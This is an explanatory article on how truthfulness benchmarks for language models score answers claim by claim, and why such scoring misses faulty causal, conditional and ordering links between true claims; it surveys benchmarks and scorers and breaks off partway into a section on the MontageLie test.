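# Why claim-by-claim truthfulness benchmarks miss faulty arguments, and how arguments can be scored

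## What do truthfulness benchmarks check?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It can write falsehoods as fluently as truths, and truthfulness benchmarks measure how often it writes falsehoods. Each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Companies run several before they release a model, and outside groups use them to compare models.

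Nearly all of these benchmarks score statements one at a time. Some consist of short questions with known answers. Others require a long answer, which a scoring program splits into atomic claims (short statements that each carry one piece of checkable information) to calculate the share that are true. But people also ask models for arguments about which treatment to choose, what caused a recession, or whether a law is working. An argument can fail even when every statement in it is true, because the statements may not support the conclusion, and a score that adds up separate statements does not measure that support.

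### Short questions with a known answer

TruthfulQA, an early and widely used benchmark published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. People often get these questions wrong because of a popular misconception (what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, for instance). The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. A reply such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could have scored 100% by never answering. The researchers therefore also reported how often replies were both true and informative. Designers of later benchmarks have chosen different ways to score a model that declines to answer.

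SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests plain recall. Each of its 4,326 questions has one short answer that nobody should dispute, and OpenAI selected questions that its GPT-4 model tended to get wrong. The later GPT-4o answered 38% of them correctly. Google then removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected the answer key to produce SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page by the research group Epoch AI, 76% of the answers in this set are a date, a person, a number or a place. A second language model grades each reply against the answer key as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

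Those three marks can be combined into one score in several ways, which reward different behaviour. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, so the model scores 60%. Google uses the harmonic mean of that 60% and the share correct among attempted questions (75%), which comes to 67% and gives some credit for declining to answer. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding the instruction "This is a guessing game, not a test" to every question. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the ranking had partly reflected willingness to guess. With it, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The test now measures knowledge more cleanly, but it no longer measures whether a model declines to answer when it does not know.

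Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *AA-Omniscience*. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Declining to answer does not lower the score, so the model in the example above gets 60 − 20 = 40. The best model in November 2025 scored 4.8, so it gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the top score is 67, from Claude Fable 5.2, on a revised question set from which Artificial Analysis, the evaluation firm behind the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the same model's accuracy at 79%.

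Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. So when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines or answers only partly. Artificial Analysis measures this separately with the hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%, so a model can have a low hallucination rate and still know rather little.

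Two versions of a model can also get similar net scores while behaving differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.57 for the model on the public part of AA-Omniscience, or 57 on the scale used above. This is slightly lower than the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the difference is within the margin of error. Yet the newer model declines to answer less often and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

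Some developers combine several such tests. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite averages scores from four: recall, web search, questions about images, and answers that must stay within a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a top score of 68.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro. The same model scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recall of isolated facts, which these tests measure best, has improved quickly.

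### Long answers, split into claims

A five-paragraph explanation has no answer key, so evaluators usually score it with a method called decompose-then-verify. They split the text into atomic claims, look for evidence on each, label each claim, and average the labels. For example, a model might write this about Marie Curie: "She was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, a wonderful achievement, and died in Paris."

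A language model first splits the passage into a list of claims, which here might be the birthplace, the birth year, the prize, the remark about the achievement, and the place of death. How finely to split is a matter of convention. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. The sentence divides naturally into one claim per state, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". The choice affects the score because every trivial truth on the list raises the average.

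Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. "She shared the Nobel Prize" becomes "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903". Keeping enough context is harder than replacing pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checking program may find articles in which Smith opposes regulating something else and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate.

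Conditions get lost in the same way. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 451 claims that SAFE, a widely used scorer, had extracted from model answers, and found 12.68% of them incomplete. About half of these had dropped a condition. For example, one answer said the gold price could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim mentioned only the fall and omitted the condition.

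The scorer then discards whatever nobody could check, which in the Curie passage is the "wonderful achievement". Even people need practice to draw this line consistently. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists opinions, predictions, hypotheticals, suggestions and advice as unverifiable. If an argument ends in a recommendation, the scorer can therefore discard its conclusion before any checking starts.

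For each remaining claim, the scorer retrieves evidence from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search. Many scorers read only the snippet under each search result, which is about 20 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Wan and colleagues show that this can leave a claim undecided even when the answer is readily available online.

A language model then compares each claim with the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Some scorers add a label for irrelevant or undecided claims. Of the four remaining claims about Curie, the evidence supports the birthplace, the birth year and the prize. It contradicts the claimed place of death, because she died in a sanatorium at Passy in the French Alps.

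The last step is the average. Factual precision is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ extracted claims = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A model's score on a whole benchmark is the mean of this number over all its answers.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established the procedure of checking a text claim by claim. They asked models to write biographies, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Biographies suit this method because they consist largely of separate facts about one person.

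Jerry Wei and colleagues extended it to open-ended questions in 2024 with SAFE, which drops claims that are irrelevant to the question and checks each remaining claim with Google searches. Because a model can score 100% on precision by making one safe claim and stopping, they also measured recall, defined as the number of supported claims divided by a target number, K, and capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 8, the Curie answer has a recall of 3/8 and an F1@K of 0.5. Liu and colleagues object to using the same K for every question, since a simple one may need three facts and a complicated one fifty. They instead measure recall against a reference list of facts for each question.

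VeriScore, by Yixiao Song and colleagues (2024), focuses on extraction. It extracts only verifiable claims and shows the extracting model the neighbouring sentences, so splitting, filtering and supplying context happen in one step.

To check how well automatic scores match human judgement, Wan and colleagues had people correct the claims and labels for a set of long answers. The human annotations gave a score of 0.792 on the researchers' own version of F1@K, which combines precision and recall. The automatic scorers gave the following scores.

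| Scorer | Score on the same answers | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.792 | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| FActScore method with Google Search | 0.919 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

FaStfact's close match should count for somewhat less because it is the researchers' own tool and the people correcting the claims started from its output. Those facts less easily explain why all four older scorers were too generous. Extraction errors are part of the problem. In one 19-sentence answer, Wan and colleagues counted 39 extraction problems among the 57 claims SAFE produced, including repetitions, unverifiable statements, and claims whose subject was unclear.

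Developers also use claim-level scoring on real traffic. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI published the rate of incorrect claims on ChatGPT production traffic with web browsing enabled. Of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's answers, 4.5% were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. OpenAI also reported the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim, which was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. The gap between the models is larger on this second measure, which is probably closer to what readers care about, since one serious error can spoil an answer even if its other claims are correct.

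### Two statistics for judging a scorer

Raw agreement between two raters can mislead, because raters who call nearly everything true will agree most of the time regardless of the claims. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people agree on 80% of claims and each calls 70% of them true, the agreement expected by chance is 58% and kappa is 0.52.

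When Liu and colleagues had single language models look for incomplete and missing claims, the average kappa with human annotations was 0.33. So they pooled the flags from three models and accepted the resulting false alarms. The pooled flags caught more than 80% of the problems that people had found.

AUC-ROC applies to scorers that give each text a number. It is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect ranking gets 100%. AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a scorer can have an excellent AUC-ROC even if all its scores are far too high.

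### Why the field settled on single claims

The simplest reason benchmarks check single claims is that they are easy to judge. Two economists may never agree on whether an essay about rent control is fair, but they can quickly settle what year a rent law took effect. Other people must be able to reproduce a benchmark's verdicts, and a question with one undisputed answer nearly guarantees that they can.

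Claim-level scoring also shows where an error is. If a benchmark marks three of an essay's forty claims as false, a developer can see which sentences contain them, which a grade of 6 out of 10 for the whole essay wouldn't show. Someone who doubts the verdict can check just those three claims.

Automated claim-by-claim checking is also cheap. Language models can check a short claim against a few search results fairly well, and a long answer contains dozens of such claims. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of claims at less than a twentieth of the price. They also re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. Human checking at that scale would be too expensive for most research groups, let alone for a company that wants to re-test every new version of a model.

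Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also made a policy argument for checking statements. In *Truthful AI* (2021), they proposed that society should hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness that apply to what a system states. Outsiders can check whether a statement is false. A rule against lying would be harder to enforce, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and nobody has a dependable way to find out what an AI system believes. Evans and colleagues therefore suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have done better. Institutions could test for these before a system goes on sale and rule on complaints afterwards, somewhat as regulators already do for advertising.

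The proposal depends on verdicts that a company, a regulator and a user would all accept, and such verdicts are easiest to get for single statements. This is a reason to score single statements, but a weaker reason to score only them. A system barred from making false statements can still mislead with true ones, and how easily claims can be checked has no bearing on how much harm misleading arguments do.

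### The vocabulary of argument

An argument consists of a conclusion and the statements someone offers as reasons for it. Logicians and philosophers have precise terms for the ways these reasons can succeed or fail.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A statement that someone offers as a reason | "Whales are mammals", as a reason for thinking that whales breathe air |
| Conclusion | The statement that the reasons are for | "So whales breathe air" |
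| Validity | The conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true | "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, although its first premise is false |
| Soundness | Validity together with true premises | "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" |
| Inductive strength | How probable the premises make a conclusion that they do not guarantee | "The bus was late on 28 of the last 30 days, so it will be late tomorrow" is strong; the same conclusion from one late bus is weak |
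| Warrant | The general rule, often unstated, that is supposed to take a reader from the evidence to the conclusion | "He has a fever, so he has an infection" relies on the rule that fevers usually come from infections |

Although "valid" often means reasonable or true in everyday speech, in logic it describes only the link between premises and conclusion, which is why the penguin argument counts as valid. Most arguments outside mathematics are not valid in this strict sense and are not meant to be. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is offering a probable conclusion, which should be judged by how probable the evidence makes it.

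The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic describes practical reasoning poorly. Lawyers, doctors and historians draw conclusions from particular facts using warrants, which are rules specific to their field that have exceptions. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever, for example, but heatstroke and some drugs also cause fevers. Much of the dispute over a practical argument is about whether its warrant applies to the particular case. The warrant is often unstated, so a program that extracts only stated claims misses it.

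## How can a passage of true claims be a bad argument?

Claim-level scoring leaves out the unstated warrant, and most scorers also discard words such as "because", "although", "if" and "so", which show how one claim bears on another. The formula for factual precision shows why a text can lose all of these words and keep its score.

### Two texts, one list of claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines factual precision as the number of supported claims divided by the number extracted. Two texts that yield the same claims with the same labels therefore get the same score, even if the claims appear in a different order.

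"The library extended its opening hours because visits had fallen" gives the fall in visits as the reason for the decision, while "The library extended its opening hours although visits had fallen" treats it as a reason against. A scorer that splits sentences into separate facts gets the same two claims from both, that the library extended its hours and that visits had fallen, so both sentences score 100% if those claims are true. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LOREFACT*, found that existing scorers often overlook such links between claims.

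Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies, but the second fails for arguments, because an argument's conclusion depends on some of the claims and would still hold without the others.

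Later work has mostly improved the labels. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 but still reports the share of claims that are supported. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives half a point for a partially supported claim. *FactReasoner* (2025) models entailment and contradiction, but uses them to estimate how likely each claim is to be true given retrieved passages. Better labels help, but they cannot restore connections between claims that the extractor has discarded.

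### An invented example

Suppose a model writes this about an invented town: "The town installed speed cameras in January 2024. Road deaths fell from 12 in 2023 to 8 in 2024, so the cameras saved four lives." Suppose the dates and figures are right, but road deaths also fell by one third over the same period in comparable towns without cameras.

A fall of one third from 12 gives 8, so the town could have expected 8 deaths without any cameras. On this comparison, the best estimate of lives saved is zero. That estimate is rough because counts this small vary a lot by chance. A town that averages ten road deaths a year could easily have 12 in one year and 8 in another. The cameras may have saved somebody, but the passage gives no good reason to think they saved four people.

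An extractor will find three plain facts here: the installation, the 12 deaths and the 8 deaths. Scorers differ in how they treat the "so" clause.

Some extractors drop the claim that the cameras prevented four deaths. The instructions for Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, give "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as an example of a sentence with nothing to check. VeriScore's instructions, printed in full in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), exclude hypotheticals, so its extractor would probably skip the claim if the model had worded it as "without the cameras, four more people would have died". The three remaining claims are true, so the passage would score 100%.

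Another extractor might list "The cameras saved four lives" as a separate claim. The checker searches the web for it. If the town's press office has made the same mistake, the search finds support and the passage scores 4/4. If nobody has written about it, the claim counts as unsupported and the passage scores 3/4. Neither score depends on whether a fall from 12 to 8 is evidence that the cameras worked.

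A more careful extractor would keep the link: "The fall in road deaths from 12 to 8 shows that the cameras saved four lives." This is the right claim to check, but the checker needs the figures for other towns, which are not in the passage and may well not turn up in a search for the claim's words. Even if the checker finds them and rejects the claim, the passage still scores 75%, the same as if the conclusion were well supported and only the month of installation were wrong.

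### What can go wrong between true claims

The camera passage makes a false causal link, and conditional links can be false in much the same way. Suppose a city's reservoir is at 35% of capacity and the city has banned hosepipes. The claim "the city bans hosepipes whenever the reservoir falls below 40%" could still be false, because the ban may have followed a burst water main.

The order in which a passage presents events can suggest that one caused another, even without a linking word such as "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. In the true version, Mike is violent, the couple break up, and Amy then goes out with another man, John. If a writer puts the outing before the violence, the story suggests that Amy provoked it. Similarly, a writer who mentions a tax cut just before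 an economic boom implies that the cut caused the boom, even if the boom began first.

A writer can also leave evidence out. A company that ran five trials of a drug and reports only the two that succeeded has written nothing false. Measures of recall, which compare an answer with a reference list, catch some omissions. Liu and colleagues describe an answer to why English was not the official language of the United States (before the executive order of March 2025 made it so). The answer confirmed that the country had no official language but never explained why. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 34% because the reference list contained reasons such as political resistance over discrimination and civil rights. Such a list covers what a full answer would mention, which may differ from the evidence against a particular conclusion. A one-sided essay could therefore cover much of the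 list and still omit the one study that undermines its conclusion.

Conclusions are often stronger than their support. "Forty adults had fewer headaches during two weeks on this supplement, so it prevents migraine" draws a general conclusion about a disease from a short trial of headaches. "It may help with headaches" would be much easier to defend. But this more careful wording could be left out of the score, since Claimify's instructions treat "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as having nothing to check.

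A word can change its meaning partway through an argument. Suppose average pay at a firm rose by 10% because the directors received large bonuses. The argument "Average pay rose by 10%, so the average employee is better off" uses "average" first to mean total pay divided by the number of staff, then to mean typical. A name can also refer to two different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixes facts about an American football figure with facts about a swimmer. The source supports each fact for one of the two men, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in 1970.

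A circular argument can consist entirely of true statements, as in "The bank is safe because its deposits are secure, and we know its deposits are secure because the bank is safe." It can even be sound in the logician's sense, because a conclusion that repeats a premise cannot be false when the premise is true. But it gives someone who doubted the bank no reason to change their mind. A program that tested perfectly for both truth and validity would still pass it.

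Finally, the premises may have nothing to do with the conclusion, as in "The senator served in the army and has three children, so her plan will cut hospital waiting times." Claimify is instructed to ignore whether a statement is relevant to the question, which is reasonable for a tool that only prepares claims for checking. SAFE filters for relevance, but not very reliably. Song and colleagues ran it on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also tests whether a claim is relevant to the user's question, not whether it supports the conclusion. If the user asked about the senator, her army service would be relevant to the question but would give no reason to believe that her plan will cut waiting times.

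Textbooks treat several of these failures as named fallacies, but a claim-level score can miss them whether or not they have a name.

### When one false claim matters

Claim-level scoring can also mark down a good argument. Suppose a model argues that a city must close a bridge. It gives four premises: a main girder has cracks, the cracks are growing, no other part could carry the load, and the safety code requires closure in such cases. It also mentions that the bridge opened in 1931, when the right year is 1932. This error doesn't affect the argument, but it lowers the score to 80%. If instead the year is right but the safety code doesn't require closure, the score is still 80%, even though the argument now depends on a false premise.

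How much the wrong year lowers the score also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another extracted 32.9. A single false claim would lower the score by about 5 percentage points with the first method and 3 with the second.

Averages are especially misleading when a conclusion needs every one of its premises. Take an argument with five premises, each of which has a 90% chance of being true, and suppose that the errors are independent. The expected factual precision is 90%. The chance that all five premises are true is

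0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, an argument with five premises has an expected score of 90% but a 41% chance of containing at least one false premise. With ten premises, that chance rises to 65%.

The 59% assumes that the premises are independent, which is a strong assumption because errors in a real text often share a source. The chance that all five premises are true could be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if they are always false together. If the premises are independent and the argument is valid, 59% is the minimum probability of the conclusion, which might be true for some other reason even if a premise is false.

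The calculation changes if any one reason is enough. Suppose a man offers five independent pieces of evidence that he was abroad on a certain day, each sufficient by itself and each with a 90% chance of being genuine. The chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Scored claim by claim, his evidence has an expected score of 90%, the same as the argument that needed all five premises. A scorer needs the argument's structure to know which calculation to use, and a list of claims does not include it.

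The original FActScore study contains a small exception to this. Its human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and one reason for doing so was that the claim depended on an earlier one that had turned out to be unsupported. Min and colleagues counted these claims against the text. The annotators therefore noticed some dependence between claims, but it could affect the score only by adding another failed item to the average.

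### Is an inference just one more claim?

Defenders of claim-level scoring can reply that "A because B" is itself a statement that is either true or false. If scorers miss such statements, only the extraction step needs to improve.

Several tools already work partly this way. The extraction prompt in *Trust Before Fusion* tells the model to extract single propositions but preserve causal claims. Metropolitansky and Larson compared several extraction tools, and one of them, when given a passage about Google letting employees spend 20% of their time on projects that interest them, kept the claim that this policy led to the creation of Gmail. The approach works well in such cases because the text states the link plainly and a search can show whether accounts of Gmail's origin credit the policy.

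The most thorough attempt is VeriFact, the scorer that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It is meant to prevent errors like the one in the gold-price forecast, where SAFE dropped the "if" clause about demand for jewellery. Without that condition, a statement about an unlikely event becomes a prediction about the gold market, and a checker will look for the wrong evidence. The same answer linked a cause to its effect with the word "making", and SAFE's claims all omitted that link.

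VeriFact begins with SAFE's list of claims. A matching program compares the list with the original answer and marks any words that appear in none of the claims. Three language models then judge whether the leftover words signal a relation of time, cause or condition, and look for claims that have lost necessary context. A language model rewrites the incomplete claims and adds a new claim for each missing relation. VeriFact searches for evidence and labels the claims only after these revisions.

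These repairs cut the average number of missing relations per answer from 1.22 to 0.76. Even one lost relation among some 25 claims could be the step on which an argument's conclusion depends. Liu and colleagues also had people complete the faulty claims by hand and ran the same checker before and after. Of the repaired claims, 24.9% changed their label; the number of supported claims fell sharply, and the number of contradicted ones rose greatly. The researchers had chosen answers with many faulty claims, so the 24.9% is not an error rate for ordinary text, but the result suggests that losing context tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

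The gold example also shows that two aims of claim extraction can conflict. Restoring the "if" makes the claim faithful to the text but also makes it hypothetical, and VeriScore's instructions exclude hypotheticals. A scorer that follows both principles would therefore discard the forecast after correcting it.

Unstated links are harder to extract. VeriFact searches for missing relations by starting from leftover words, and a link that the writer only implied leaves none. If the invented passage had read "The town installed cameras. The next year, deaths fell by a third. Other towns should do the same", readers would still infer that the cameras caused the fall. An extractor could write that inference down, but the result would be a guess at what the writer meant. Different extractors would produce different guesses, so a benchmark would lose some of the reproducibility that made single claims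 attractive.

Inferences that span paragraphs cause another problem. VeriScore's extractor normally works on one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context. An essay may give its premises in the second, fifth and eighth paragraphs and its conclusion in the tenth. To list that inference as a claim, the extractor would have to write something like "the facts in paragraphs two, five and eight together show that the city should close the bridge". This has only the form of a claim. Nobody can look it up, and the checker would have to evaluate the whole argument to label it, which splitting the text was meant to avoid.

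Even a short link between claims can be difficult to check. Song and colleagues discuss the sentence that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Confirming the victory and the reputation does not confirm that the victory solidified the reputation. If the extractor keeps the sentence whole, the checker needs a source that connects the two. In their study of 320 claims, annotators found 55% supported by search results, about 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. A common reason for an inconclusive verdict was that no result confirmed the connection between the parts of a claim. When Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims using full web pages and further searches, they confirmed one and found weak evidence against another.

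VeriScore puts inconclusive and contradicted claims in a single "unsupported" category, so a good inference that nobody has published gets the same mark as a falsehood. This would penalise original reasoning in particular, since its steps are the least likely to appear in search results.

The word "because" can introduce a cause, as in "the road is wet because it rained", or a reason for believing something, as in "it must have rained, because the road is wet". An extractor that treats the second sentence as a causal claim will produce the statement that the wet road caused the rain, and the checker will mark a sensible inference as false. To assess the inference, the checker has to measure its inductive strength, which is how strongly a wet road supports the conclusion that it rained.

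Perhaps the clearest counterexample to the reply is an argument that reaches a true conclusion through bad reasoning. "My grandfather smoked and died of lung cancer, so smoking causes lung cancer" has a true premise and a true conclusion, but one death is very weak evidence for a general causal claim. A checker that searches for the sentence will find overwhelming evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and may well label the whole statement supported because of medical studies that aren't part of the argument.

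Fact-checking systems can make the same kind of mistake. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a system checking a sentence that describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim says only that Miller "has been described as an architect", the system may find a page about a building architect named John Miller and return the right verdict based on irrelevant evidence. They found that for 7% to 10% of claims, depending on the extraction tool and the search engine, both the shortened claim and its full version had supporting evidence, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note that automated fact-checkers routinely write justifications for their verdicts, but that the field has no stated criterion requiring the evidence to entail the justification.

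An older, more general objection to treating inferences as claims comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". In it, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, then so is the conclusion. The tortoise agrees, then asks why it should accept the conclusion given these three premises. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without answering the question. Similarly, adding "A supports B" to an extractor's list makes the list more complete, but someone still has to judge whether the items together support the conclusion.

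Even if a scorer extracts the crucial link and correctly labels it false, it still has to combine that label with the others. *TriQua* (2026) keeps more context than most scorers by attaching qualifiers to each basic fact, and it counts each fact and each qualifier as one unit. If such a scorer recorded a false "because" as a qualifier in an answer with 40 units, the error would lower the score by 2.5 percentage points, even if the entire argument depended on it.

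## Do factuality scorers notice when true claims are wrongly joined?

Several research groups have tested this by inserting faulty connections into texts and running existing scorers on the altered texts. Two of the groups also built scorers to detect such faults.

### Explanations with planted errors

LOREFACT is a set of 1,080 long answers that Xie and colleagues produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose 36 topics, from astronomy to law, and collected 30 questions on each that call for an explanation, such as why some economies suffer hyperinflation. For each question, GPT-4o wrote ten true and ten false short claims. It then wrote at least two sentences joining claims by cause, condition, time order or concession ("although"). The instructions required each sentence to contain a logical error. Finally, GPT-4o wrote an answer of at least 500 words that included all of them.

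Claim-level scoring gives 100% to the sentence "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth," for example, because both halves are true. But a planet's mass does not directly determine how fast it rotates, which depends more on the angular momentum it acquired as it formed. Venus has more than seven times the mass of Mars and takes 243 days to turn once.

Three graduate students labelled all the linked sentences in the answers, including those GPT-4o had added on its own. They recorded whether each claim was true, which relation joined the claims, and whether that relation held. Two students labelled each answer and the third settled disagreements. They found 5,706 linked sentences, a little over five per answer, and marked the logic of 4,429 as false. The first two students agreed in 92% of cases. If that figure refers to the true-or-false label for the logic,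 it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

Existing scorers gave these answers high marks: 93.0 out of 100 from SAFE, 93.3 from VeriScore and 89.2 from Factcheck-GPT, a third scorer that splits text into claims. Xie and colleagues estimated that SAFE kept about 3% of the annotated relations when splitting the answers, and the other two kept about 1%, so most of the false links were never checked. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that bats use echolocation mainly at night because it works by sound and echoes. SAFE extracted four claims from this sentence, three of them about how echolocation works, and scored it 4/4.

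The comparison leaves out VeriFact, the scorer that adds missing relations back to the list of claims, so it does not show how much improved extraction would have helped. LOREFACT is also not purely a test of true claims wrongly joined, because GPT-4o could make a sentence faulty by using one of the ten false claims, which an ordinary scorer might catch. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error.

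Xie and colleagues also tested the scorers on 50 real statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, choosing statements that involve a logical relation. SAFE omitted the relation in 60% of them, VeriScore in 78% and Factcheck-GPT in 48%. These rates are high but much lower than on the GPT-4o answers, possibly because when a politician claims in one sentence that a policy caused a result, the causal link is the main thing to extract. With only 50 statements, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of SAFE and Factcheck-GPT could easily be reversed.

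### Checking the links as well

LoRe-Factcheck, the scorer that Xie and colleagues propose, keeps the usual check of single claims and adds a check of the links between them. GPT-4o first turns the text into self-contained sentences that can be checked. For each one, the program calculates a content score, which is the factual precision of that sentence alone. GPT-4o also decides whether the sentence joins its claims by one of the four relations. If it does, the program searches Google for evidence about the link, and five language models vote on whether the link holds. The majority verdict gives a link score of 1 or 0. (Xie and colleagues call this number LogicScore, which is also the name of a separate method.)

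The score for a linked sentence is then

sentence score = α × content score + β × link score, where α + β = 1

Xie and colleagues set α and β to 0.5, so the sentence about Mars scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A sentence without a link keeps its content score. The overall score, LoReFactScore, is the average over all sentences. Scoring one answer takes about 110 language model calls and costs about $0.32.

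LoRe-Factcheck gave the LOREFACT answers an average score of 59.2, which is 30 to 34 points below the older scorers. Without the link check, its score rose to 89.0, so the link check accounts for nearly all of the gap. Xie and colleagues describe the lower score as more faithful to the text, but a scorer that rejected far too many links would also give a low score to answers full of planted errors. They could have compared 59.2 with the correct score, calculated from their annotators' labels, but they don't report one.

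The size of the gap also depends on the equal weighting. For a fixed set of verdicts, the overall score falls linearly as β rises, so the published numbers are enough to calculate the score at other weights. With β at 0.25 the answers would have scored about 74, and with β at 1 about 30. The experiments give no reason to prefer one of these weights over another. A fixed weight also cannot reflect how much of the argument relies on a link. An answer of ten true sentences would still score 95% if the last sentence drew the conclusion with a false "so".

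A more direct test is how often the program's verdicts on links match the annotators'. Xie and colleagues break the results down by relation.

| Relation | Sentences | Relation named correctly | Reported accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3,358 | 82.07% | 76.95% |
| Conditional | 1,551 | 75.31% | 70.28% |
| Temporal | 473 | 72.09% | 68.08% |
| Concessive | 324 | 70.06% | 64.81% |
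| All | 5,706 | 78.71% | 73.70% |

A program that always answered "false" would be right about 4,429 of the 5,706 sentences, or 77.6%, which is higher than the 73.7% reported for LoRe-Factcheck. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Xie and colleagues measure accuracy only on the roughly 4,491 sentences whose relation LoRe-Factcheck named correctly, and they do not report how many of those are false. Always answering "false" would score 71.6% on these sentences if they include all 1,277 true ones, and 98.6% if they include all 4,429 false ones. By this measure, LoRe-Factcheck is at most about two points better than a constant answer and may be much worse.

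The accuracies in the table may be shares of all sentences, which would not match the definition. The 76.95% for causal sentences matches 2,584 out of all 3,358, but no whole number out of the 2,756 whose relation the program identified correctly gives that percentage. The same is true of the other three relations. If a sentence counted as correct only when both its relation and its verdict were right, the program gave the right verdict on about 94% of the sentences whose relation it identified correctly, which would be a good result. If only the verdict counted, the program did worse than it would have by always answering "false". Separate accuracies for true and false sentences would show which way the sentences were scored.

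In a sample of 50 errors, Xie and colleagues found that the program often missed links that had no clear linking word. One sentence reported that ocean acidification had sped up coral bleaching and that "meanwhile" reef fish had declined. The annotators read this as implying a cause, but GPT-4o treated the two as separate observations. The program also accepted a false claim that seasonal temperature differences would vanish "completely" if the Earth's axis had no tilt, when only most of the difference would disappear. Xie and colleagues add that their method does not check whether a longer chain of reasoning is consistent.

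### True events in a false order

MontageLie (Zheng et al., 2025) is a cleaner test because it changes only the order of events. Each of its 1,303 items has a source text and a correct summary. About half the sources are literary texts, and the rest are transcripts of television series.

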